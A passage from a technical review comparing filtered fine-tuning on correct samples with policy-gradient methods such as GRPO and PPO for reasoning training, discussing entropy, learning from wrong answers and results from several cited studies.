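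Real networks can distinguish between prompts to some extent, so the trade-off need not be this strict. Sharing can also help, because training on one prompt may raise the pass rate on another, even if the filter has never accepted a sample for it. This can't happen under the ideal formula, because each prompt's new distribution depends only on the base model's answers to that prompt.

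## Training only on correct samples, compared with GRPO and PPO

A filter and a policy gradient can begin with nearly the same update and still produce different models after hundreds of updates, so comparing the methods requires full training runs. Xiong and colleagues found a filtering method within 0.2 points of GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, but Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found one 8 to 11 points behind on a counting task. Both results can be right, because Xiong and colleagues kept drawing new samples from the improving model, while Chaudhry drew all of the filter's samples from the base model before training began.

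### A near tie on mathematics problems

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized for mathematics, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller general model. The prompts came from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from high-school exercises to olympiad problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four samples for each of 1,024 prompts. They then updated the model more than once on those 4,096 samples before generating new ones.

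They tried two versions of filtering. RAFT is plain filtered fine-tuning. RAFT++ adds clipping and *importance weights*, which correct for reusing samples and are also used in PPO and GRPO. RAFT++ therefore amounts to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, plus clipping. Unlike REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, neither version learns from wrong samples.

Average accuracy over three benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem, was as follows (in percent):

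| Method | Learns from wrong samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement over the base model, and RAFT++ achieved 99%. On the Llama model, they achieved 84% and 95%. Xiong and colleagues tuned each method separately but don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, so a difference of 0.2 points doesn't show which of two methods is better. The 3.8-point gap between RAFT and RAFT++ on Qwen is more substantial. In this experiment, correcting for out-of-date samples mattered more than learning from incorrect samples. The importance weights used for this correction had to be clipped, because without clipping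 they made the results worse than plain RAFT's.

RAFT++ and GRPO reached similar scores, but RAFT++ improved faster at first, slowed markedly around iteration 100 and ended slightly behind. By iteration 100, the model had trained on about 102,000 prompts, an eighth of the collection, so it had not run out of new problems. But its entropy had fallen much faster than under GRPO and then levelled off. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, because a model whose samples are all alike rarely finds a new way to solve a problem.

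Easy prompts are one likely reason for the difference in entropy. GRPO does not train on a prompt whose four samples are all correct. RAFT++ trains on all four, which makes their wording more likely than other wording that is just as good. This push averages to zero over all the batches the model might have drawn, but each actual batch favours the samples in it, and the loss of variety accumulates. Xiong and colleagues' runs with REINFORCE fit this account, since entropy was steadier when they dropped the prompts whose samples were all correct or all wrong.

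The plateau also depends on the clipping limit. On the Llama model, Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28% and kept the limit on decreases at 20%. This kept entropy more stable, and the modified RAFT++ did better than the original late in training. A model trained only on correct samples can therefore keep some of the variety in its outputs.

### Prompts with no correct sample

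Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO did better than REINFORCE. They started from REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 on the Llama model and changed one part at a time. Dropping every prompt whose four samples were all wrong raised the training reward most, while dropping only the prompts whose samples were all correct did little. Dropping both kinds gave a slightly better reward, and also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores prompts with no correct sample. Reinforce-Rej, their name for REINFORCE without either kind of prompt, scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, level with GRPO.

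Another of their variants, whose only change is to subtract the mean reward of the four samples, is evidence against this reading. As in GRPO, a prompt whose samples are all wrong or all correct then gives no gradient, so the variant ignores exactly the prompts that Reinforce-Rej removes. But it did not improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from the base model.

The two variants differ in how they treat the remaining prompts. If one sample in four is correct, subtracting the mean gives it a weight of +1.5 and each wrong sample −0.5. If three are correct, each gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −1.5. Reinforce-Rej always uses +1 and −1. Depending on how the training code averages over a batch, removing prompts may also enlarge the update from those that remain. Either difference could matter, so ignoring prompts with no correct sample is not enough to explain GRPO's success. GRPO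 combines mean subtraction, which was unsuccessful on its own, with division by the standard deviation, which added almost nothing elsewhere in the ablation. Results from one small model, measured by training reward, probably can't show more precisely how much each step contributes.

Prompts with no correct sample produce noisy gradients, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, but the algebra doesn't support their suggestion that these gradients are also misleading. For fresh groups of four, the average REINFORCE update with rewards of 1 and −1 is 2∇p, where p is the pass rate, and groups with no correct sample contribute (1 − p)³∇p of it. At a pass rate of 0.1, that is 36% of the total, and it points towards a higher pass rate. The update from a single such group is noisy because it only lowers the probability of four particular wrong answers, and that probability may move to other wrong answers.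 Dropping these groups presumably helps because it removes this noise.

The ablation concerns GRPO's lead over REINFORCE. It can't explain a lead over filtering, because filtering already ignores prompts with no correct sample.

### A gap of about ten points on a counting task

Chaudhry asked whether GRPO outperforms filtering because it concentrates on prompts that the model sometimes solves. If so, filtering should perform as well as GRPO when it trains on the same prompts. Before the first training run, Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, the results that would refute them and the criterion for a real effect.

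The problems apply a series of operations to a range of integers. For example, a problem might be to take the integers from 10 to 50, keep the even ones, replace each with the sum of its digits and give the largest result, which is 12. Both methods trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on Qwen3-4B-Base and left the original weights fixed.

Chaudhry drew eight samples per problem from the base model and called a problem easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. The three sets of training prompts were 100 easy prompts, 100 mixed prompts with about a third from each level, and a curated set of 73 of the mixed prompts. Each curated prompt had at least one correct and one wrong sample, so GRPO could learn from it.

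GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight samples per prompt, for a total of 19,200 samples. The filtering method drew the same number from the base model, 192 for each of 100 prompts, then trained on the correct ones for four or eight epochs. Chaudhry spent 27 runs tuning the filtering method's learning rate and number of epochs, but used a single GRPO recipe from earlier work without tuning it, so any unfairness in the tuning favoured filtering.

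The base model solved 67.3% of 300 new problems when it chose its most probable token at every step. After training, the averages over three runs were:

| Training prompts | Filtered, one round | Filtered, three rounds | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | | 74.3 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6 | | 78.8 |
| 73 curated | 66.9 | 70.1 | 77.8 |

GRPO beat one-round filtering by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed prompts and 10.9 on the curated prompts. Only the curated comparison was in the registered plan, and in it GRPO had 19,200 samples while filtering had 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results, and gave both methods the same number of samples. GRPO's lead was similar in all three, so its extra samples in the curated comparison probably do not explain the lead.

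GRPO's models also wrote longer answers, and the scoring counted any answer that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if all the filtered models' cut-off answers were right and all of GRPO's were wrong. On a separate set of 200 harder problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers, which is too many to draw a conclusion.

The filter scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that they would recover most of the gap. But a fixed list can't fully reproduce GRPO's selection, which changes as the model learns. On the mixed prompts, the share of groups with no signal rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

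Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29%, the one-round filtered models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. On easy problems, all of these trained models scored 92% to 97%. GRPO mainly made rare successes more reliable, since the base model already solved nearly every problem tested when it had 64 attempts.

One round of filtering barely changed the base model's accuracy, so the experiment is a weak test of what filtering can do. Accuracy did rise when the model sampled at random, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, compared with 70% to 77% for GRPO. But a control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% on the same measure, so filtering may have taught the model little more than to state an answer and stop.

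Its training set may be part of the reason. The filter kept every correct sample apart from exact duplicates, so easy prompts dominated. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples, or 7.5%. That is about 17 samples per hard prompt, compared with 112 per other prompt. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of samples kept per prompt might narrow the gap, but did not test this.

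In the three-round version, each round drew 64 samples per prompt from the latest model and continued training it. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. That gain is only slightly larger than the 2.3 points that accuracy could change when Chaudhry evaluated the same model on a different machine. The three-round version also made more updates than the one-round version, so fresh samples may not explain the whole gain. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences, including GRPO's use of wrong samples, its higher learning rate and its 300 refreshes. The experiment covers one artificial task and one model, so the gap may be larger or smaller on others.

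### Expert iteration against PPO

Earlier comparisons between filtering and PPO also gave mixed results. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round of expert iteration, the current model generated 96 samples per question, a filter removed wrong answers and duplicates, and training restarted from the original pre-trained model.

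When its initial samples came from a model already trained on worked solutions, expert iteration reached 48% on GSM8K at the smaller size and 53% at the larger. The best versions of PPO reached 46% and 51%. Without worked solutions, PPO reached 32% and 41%, one point above expert iteration at each size. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration reached 58% and 69%, compared with 44% and 51% for PPO.

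In the runs that used worked solutions, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 samples, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day to train, because memory limits slowed PPO's sampling. In the runs without worked solutions, Havrilla and colleagues also tried four samples per question instead of 96. Expert iteration then needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K, but its final accuracy was a few points lower than with 96.

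Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found the opposite result with much smaller models they pre-trained themselves. PPO brought a 150-million-parameter model to 60% on GSM8K, while expert iteration left the same model below 45% after three rounds with 64 samples per problem. Two rounds of expert iteration improved billion-parameter models only marginally.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration did badly because every round restarted from the base model. But Havrilla and colleagues restarted in the same way and found restarting crucial for the best performance. Restarting may hurt performance more when the model is small or the training after each restart is short. Zhao and colleagues trained the base model for two epochs on each filtered set, whereas PPO made ten passes over the problems without restarting. The two methods processed similar numbers of training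 samples in total, but the final expert-iteration model had trained directly on only the last round's samples.

### Why the results differ

The gap can also change with the model even if the task stays the same. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to answer questions about weather data by writing and running code. For the filtered training set, they drew about 5,700 samples from the base model for 710 questions and kept at most two fully correct ones per question. The RL run used a variant of GRPO and 2,816 samples. The table gives these results and the earlier ones in percent. Scores are comparable only within a row.

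| Comparison | Training problems | Rounds of sampling for the filter | Filtered | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B | About 860,000 | Every iteration | 56.1 | 56.3 (GRPO) |
| Havrilla and colleagues, Llama-2 13B, no worked solutions | About 7,500 | 5 | 40 | 41 (PPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 150 million parameters | About 7,500 | 3 | Below 45 | 60 (PPO) |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen 4B | 710 | 1 | 49.8 | 57.2 (GRPO variant) |
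| Yu and colleagues, Qwen 27B | 710 | 1 | 67.5 | 68.7 (GRPO variant) |
| Chaudhry, Qwen 4B | 73 | 1 | 66.9 | 77.8 (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry, Qwen 4B | 73 | 3 | 70.1 | 77.8 (GRPO) |

The clearest difference between Chaudhry's experiment and that of Xiong and colleagues is how often the filter gets fresh samples. Suppose a filter draws 200 samples for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 and keeps the 10 correct ones. If training on other prompts raises the pass rate to 0.30, a new draw of 200 would give it 60 correct samples, some of which may use methods the base model rarely tried. A filter that never resamples still has only the original 10. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, each new model trained on its predecessors' valid plans. On a block-stacking task, the base model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

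Even infrequent refreshing can help. *KARL* (2026) describes an RL method for search agents that collects a large batch of samples, makes a few large updates and repeats. Three rounds raised the score on a biomedical question-answering task from 66.0 to 85.0, with a clear gain in each round. This shows that three refreshes can be enough for RL, but *KARL* does not test whether they are enough for filtering.

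Even with new samples drawn throughout training, Samineni and colleagues' correct-only version fell well behind GRPO on Countdown with one of their three models. Chaudhry did not run a filter that resamples at every step, which would have separated the effect of fresh samples from that of learning from wrong ones.

Chaudhry's gap is probably due partly to the imbalance between easy and hard prompts, since GRPO gained most on hard problems and the filtered data contained few samples from them. But this imbalance does not explain why Xiong and colleagues' filter did so well, because they also kept every correct sample, which gave easy prompts the same advantage. Yu and colleagues removed most of the imbalance by keeping at most two samples per question, and their filter still trailed RL by 7.4 points on the smaller model. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the RL reward and the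 test both gave partial credit for near misses, while the filter kept only samples with full credit.

The number of prompts matters because a filter with few prompts must reuse its samples. Chaudhry's filter made four passes over about 80 samples per mixed prompt. Further passes over such a set increasingly teach the model to repeat those particular solutions. In Xiong and colleagues' first 100 iterations, the model could have seen a new problem every time. Both new problems and fresh samples were plentiful, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed to the filter's success.

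The length of the run can also affect which method appears better. If Xiong and colleagues had stopped well before iteration 100, RAFT++ would have been ahead of GRPO. Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration levelled off after two rounds when it began with worked solutions and after four or five when it did not. *OptProver* (2026), which applies expert iteration to formal mathematical proofs, likewise reports the largest gain in the first round and smaller ones afterwards, as the unsolved problems became harder. Run length does not easily explain Chaudhry's result, though. Chaudhry used 19,200 samples, fewer than Xiong and colleagues used in five iterations, and at that stage their filter was improving faster than GRPO. But Chaudhry's GRPO spread those samples over 300 updates, so the lengths of the two runs are hard to compare.

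A stronger starting model may leave less for RL to add. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 32% of the 4-billion-parameter model's samples passed the filter, compared with 55% for the 27-billion-parameter model, and RL's lead over filtering shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2. Each setting was run only once and tested on 125 questions that were also used to choose the checkpoints, so the small differences at the larger size mean little. The pattern loosely fits the other results, in which filtering did badly with Zhao and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model and well with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already specialized in mathematics.

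### Filtered stages in current training pipelines

Technical reports from 2026 often describe pipelines that use filtering and RL for different purposes. Filtering can prepare a model for RL. *T²PO* (2026) describes training for agents that act over many turns, where the base model often produces malformed actions that add noise to RL. The model first attempts the tasks, and one epoch of training on its high-scoring attempts teaches it to produce valid actions. More epochs reduced the training loss but weakened the model's reasoning and made the later RL less effective.

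Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that such a warm-up does not always help. For the 27-billion-parameter model, filtering followed by RL gave the highest score, 70.8% against 68.7% for RL alone. For the 4-billion-parameter model, filtering followed by RL scored 52.1%, below the 57.2% for RL alone. They therefore used the warm-up only for the larger model when they later trained both models to write weather reports.

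Filtering can also help extend the reasoning a model learned through RL to many more questions. According to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, RL improves reasoning but is an inefficient way to extend it to a large number of questions. The developers therefore had the model from the first RL stage answer a large pool of questions, and filtered the results down to about a million worked examples. They trained a clean pre-trained checkpoint on these examples and used it to start the second RL stage. Restarting this way lets the new model learn the selected reasoning without inheriting every other change that RL made to the weights.

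*DeepSeek-R1* used filtered data partly to repair the side effects of RL. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek's first model trained by RL alone wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek later added supervised training and rejection sampling to correct this while keeping the reasoning. It also trained smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 samples curated with the finished model, and they outperformed the small models it trained directly with RL. The Qwen models were learning from a stronger model's successes, which gave them solutions they might rarely have produced themselves.

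Several developers use filtering to combine specialist models into one. *MintAct* (2026) describes a model that operates phones, desktop computers and websites and uses visual tools. Its developers trained a specialist for each of these four areas with RL, had each specialist attempt tasks in its area, and used another model to select the successful attempts. They then trained a single model on those attempts. The filter kept about 38,000 phone attempts but only 7,000 website attempts, so the developers gave each area a quarter of the training mix. This avoids the problem in Chaudhry's pool, where the tasks with the most successes dominated.

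The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes a similar procedure for product, video, advertising and live-stream recommendations. Training on the specialist models' successful samples did not always produce a better first recommendation than RL on all four areas together, but its advantage grew as the model made more recommendations, up to 64. This training started from the jointly trained model and added what the specialists had learned, so the gain may come as much from the specialists as from filtering.

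*ProofOptimizer* (2025) found the same pattern in a more direct comparison, using models that shorten formal proofs. RL did better with one attempt, but expert iteration did better when the best of 32 attempts counted. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that filtering reduces variety faster than GRPO. The training schedule may explain the difference. RAFT++ updates the same model hundreds of times, each time on samples from a policy that has already narrowed, whereas expert iteration usually has only a few rounds. Zhao and colleagues' expert-iteration runs, which restarted from the base model each time, also preserved more of the original mix of answer formats than PPO did.

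In the pipelines for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, *MintAct* and *OneReason*, the filter selects from the output of models that RL has already improved, so the success of these stages is not evidence that filtering could have replaced the earlier RL. Specialists can also be combined without filtering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained its specialists with supervised learning and GRPO, then merged them by *on-policy distillation*, which Kuaishou also tested. In this method, the merged model writes its own samples, and a specialist scores each token by how likely the specialist would have been to choose it. The merged model therefore also gets feedback on its unsuccessful attempts, which a filter would discard.

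## What learning from wrong answers adds

Filtering discards wrong samples, while GRPO, PPO and most other policy gradient methods use them to make similar answers less likely. Xiong and colleagues' filter came close to GRPO without learning from wrong samples, but experiments that train on only correct or only wrong samples find large differences in how varied the model's answers remain. In some of these experiments, training on only one kind breaks the model.

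### Where the probability goes

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let π be the probability of the sampled token and A the advantage. A gradient step changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to A(1 − π), and changes every other token's logit in proportion to −A times its own probability. If A is negative, the sampled token's logit falls and all the others rise, with the most probable of them rising most.

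Suppose the model has written "17 × 4 =" and is choosing among four tokens. The table shows each token's probability, in percent, before and after one small step (0.1 times the changes above), taken with an advantage of either +1 for 68 or −1 for 58.

| Next token | Before | After rewarding 68 | After penalizing 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (correct) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| 58 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
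| 64 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| One other token | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Rewarding the correct answer, 68, lowers the probability of every other token. Penalizing the wrong answer 58 moves nearly all of the freed probability to 68, but only because the model already favoured 68. Another wrong answer, 64, also gains slightly, and it would have gained the most if the model had favoured it instead.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyse these changes and describe two ways penalties are self-limiting. If the sampled token had a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − π is only 0.01, so a penalty hardly affects high-probability tokens such as the grammar and stock phrases in a wrong answer. And once the model stops making an error, there are no new samples of it to penalize.

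Training only on correct samples concentrates probability on them and tends to lower entropy, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' runs. Penalizing a wrong token can lower or raise entropy, depending on how likely the token was. In the example, penalizing 58 lowers entropy from 1.65 to 1.63 bits because 58 was not the most likely token. If 58 had started at 50% and 68 at 30%, the same penalty would have raised entropy to 1.67 bits. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in real training, larger penalties on high-probability tokens in wrong samples raised entropy, and larger penalties on low-probability tokens lowered it.

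### Comparing correct and wrong samples in a group

Wrong samples also let training compare how often a step appears in successes and in failures. If a step appears in most of the failures for a prompt, its presence in one success is weak evidence that it helped. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives how GRPO uses this comparison for any feature of an answer, such as a step.

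In a group of G samples, n are correct. The feature appears in k+ of the correct samples and k− of the G − n wrong ones.

1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G.
2. Each correct sample therefore has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each wrong one −√(n/(G − n)).
3. Adding the advantages of all samples that contain the feature gives k+ √((G − n)/n) − k− √(n/(G − n)).
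4. This equals √(n(G − n)) × [k+/n − k−/(G − n)].

The square root in front is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. GRPO strengthens a feature if it is more common among the correct samples than among the wrong ones, and weakens it if it is less common.

Suppose two of eight samples are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two correct samples and five of the six wrong ones. The shortcut's rate among correct samples minus its rate among wrong ones is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO suppresses it. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every token in the two correct samples, including the shortcut.

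The copying matters less when the filter gets fresh samples more often, because repeated filtering can also remove the shortcut, even though it never trains on a failure. The model used the shortcut in six of its eight samples, but only half of the accepted samples contain it, so a model that fits the accepted samples exactly would use it 50% of the time, down from 75%. If answers with the shortcut continue to succeed one time in six and answers without it one time in two, a second round of sampling and filtering would lower its share to 25%, and a third to 10%.

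Abdulsalam and colleagues note that filtering and the policy gradient have the same average direction on fresh samples. They differ in finite batches, where GRPO subtracts a feature's actual frequency among the failures and filtering does not. This difference can be large in practice. In their artificial rewriting task, filtering left many more invalid steps than GRPO.

### Training on only one kind of sample

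Zhu and colleagues tested correct and wrong samples separately in full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight samples per prompt. One version used only correct samples, with a reward of 1, and another used only wrong samples, with a reward of −1. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both but gave correct samples a weight of 0.1. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, on MATH test problems and two contests.

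| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC 2023, k = 1 | AMC 2023, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
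| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, training only on wrong samples achieved 95% of GRPO's improvement in pass@1, although it never directly raised the probability of a correct answer. It also left pass@256 at the base model's level. Training only on correct samples did nearly as well at k = 1, but from k = 4 onwards it solved fewer MATH problems than the base model. The contest results at k = 256 are less reliable, because AIME has only 30 problems and one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

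The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which can answer either directly or after reasoning at length. Zhu and colleagues trained it in its direct mode. Training only on wrong samples raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model in its reasoning mode. Training only on correct samples produced no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH. The model clearly already had the ability, and penalizing the direct mode's errors was enough to bring it out.

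These penalties worked well at first, but performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong samples for hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem, so even a small weight on correct samples seems to help keep training stable.

Tang and colleagues tested three models and found that neither kind of sample was sufficient on its own. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability and skips prompts whose samples are all correct or all wrong.

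- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind alone raised the training reward, but less than both together. Training only on wrong samples matched DAPO on pass@32 without exceeding it.
- On a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, either kind alone damaged performance.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training only on correct samples taught the model to guess answers without working through the steps. Training only on wrong samples made the reward fluctuate, and the model eventually produced garbled text.

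The guessing problem also appears in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026). On the number game Countdown, models trained only on correct samples gave answers with no reasoning. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, reward and answer length collapsed within 20 steps. Yet Samineni and colleagues' correct-only version beat GRPO on the same game with their smallest model, so training only on correct samples does not always hurt accuracy.

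Tang and colleagues also measured novelty by counting short word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. Training only on wrong samples produced the most new sequences, and training only on correct samples produced the fewest. They conclude that wrong samples encourage discovery, but garbled text also contains many new word sequences, so the measure doesn't separate useful discoveries from noise.

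Giving correct samples half the weight of wrong ones produced the best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers then designed a method that puts extra weight on unlikely tokens in correct samples and likely tokens in wrong ones, the two changes that had kept entropy high. It beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on average across the three models. The extra weight had to shrink during training because performance collapsed if it stayed in place too long.

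### Valid steps inside wrong answers

A wrong answer usually contains correct work. In the eight samples for 17 × 24, the correct step 17 × 20 = 340 appears in one of the three samples that earn a reward and three of the five that don't. The group comparison gives 1/3 − 3/5, or about −0.27, so GRPO makes this correct step less likely. The false step 17 × 20 = 330 appears only in a sample whose errors cancel, so the same comparison gives it +1/3. Over many groups, the correct step should be more common among successes, but any one group can make it less likely.

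In some cases, penalizing wrong answers cancels most of the benefit to correct ones, so the probability of a correct answer barely rises during training or even falls. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) calls this *lazy likelihood displacement*. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that the effect is stronger if the wrong answer had a low probability when the model produced it, or if the model's internal representation of it closely resembles that of a correct answer.

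That resemblance also helps make a wrong answer informative. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do, and describes training a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning. Still, penalizing every token in a near miss is risky.

In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to penalize only what distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones. For each prompt, they collect the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network) from the correct samples and find the 64 directions along which these states vary most. For each token in a wrong sample, they measure how much of its state lies outside those directions. The penalty is reduced for tokens whose states lie mostly within them and full for tokens whose states lie far outside. Correct samples have a weight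 of 0.1, as in Weighted-REINFORCE.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Base model | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The comparison between ResRL and Weighted-REINFORCE is the most informative because both give correct samples the same small weight. ResRL scores 1.1 to 4.9 points higher, so reducing the penalty on shared material appears to help. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ResRL scores 43.2%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 32.8% for Weighted-REINFORCE.

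The size of the method's lead over GRPO is less certain. Lin and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every method, which may have suited some better than others. In their runs on Qwen3-8B, DAPO scored about 10 points below GRPO, whereas Tang and colleagues found it slightly ahead on the base version of that model. Lin and colleagues' projection also measures resemblance rather than validity, so it may spare a false step that looks much like a correct one.

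### Limiting the penalty

Penalizing a wrong answer can lower its log-probability without limit, whereas the log-probability of a correct answer can't rise above zero, where the model is certain to give it. The penalty also doesn't determine which answer replaces the wrong one. If every sample for a prompt fails, the probability may move to new wrong answers, which the next update then penalizes.

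In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) add two limits and train only on wrong samples, because some verifiers can prove an answer wrong but not right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few public tests may still fail others. On three programming benchmarks, 21% to 65% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Rewarding those programs would teach the model whatever shortcuts let them pass.

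The first limit weakens the penalty as an answer becomes rarer. Let q be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. In the simplest setting of the method, the gradient is multiplied by 2q/(1 + q). This factor is 1 if the probability has not changed and 0.18 once it has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

The second limit multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passes the verifier. If three of eight samples pass, the five failures get 3/8 of the usual penalty. If none pass, the update is zero. The method uses the passing samples only for this count and doesn't train on their text. In an ablation with Qwen3-4B, adding this group weight did better than both the self-limiting penalty alone and ordinary training on wrong samples.

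The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

| Training | CodeContests, k = 1 | CodeContests, k = 512 | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 | LiveCodeBench, k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| Negative-only optimization | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

Negative-only optimization solved far more problems than GRPO with 512 attempts but did worse with one. On LiveCodeBench, its pass@1 was even slightly below the base model's. A developer who can test hundreds of candidate programs might prefer it, but GRPO would be better for a user who wants one good answer. Zhu and colleagues found almost no such disadvantage with one attempt on MATH, possibly because their verifier was more reliable and their base model already solved most of the problems. Xu and colleagues also trained GRPO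 with rewards that included many false positives, so we can't tell from their experiment how the methods would compare with an accurate verifier.

### Success without explicit penalties

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue that explicit penalties for wrong answers are unnecessary. They reason that a few wrong samples cover almost none of the many ways to fail, and that raising the probability of correct answers lowers the probability of wrong ones anyway, because probabilities sum to one. The second point is true, but this equally lowers the probability of correct answers that the model did not sample, so it does not provide the comparison between successes and failures that GRPO makes.

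Their method, POPO, trains only on correct samples from the current model and gives more weight to those the model finds more likely. To keep training stable, it maintains a second copy of the model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first. A penalty keeps the internal representations of the two copies similar, and another term encourages high entropy. Average pass@8 over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was as follows:

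| Model | GRPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 47.8 | 50.2 |

POPO scores higher than GRPO on all six models, which is good evidence that a method can match GRPO without penalizing wrong samples. It is weaker evidence that wrong samples are useless, because POPO also stabilizes training differently. With the smallest Qwen model, POPO averaged 37.3% on the two ablation benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 33.3%. POPO fell below GRPO without the slow-moving copy (30.9%), without the representation penalty (31.7%) or with equal weights on correct samples (32.9%). Xu and Fang did not add the same stabilizers to GRPO, and they report only pass@8, so the effect on single attempts is unknown.

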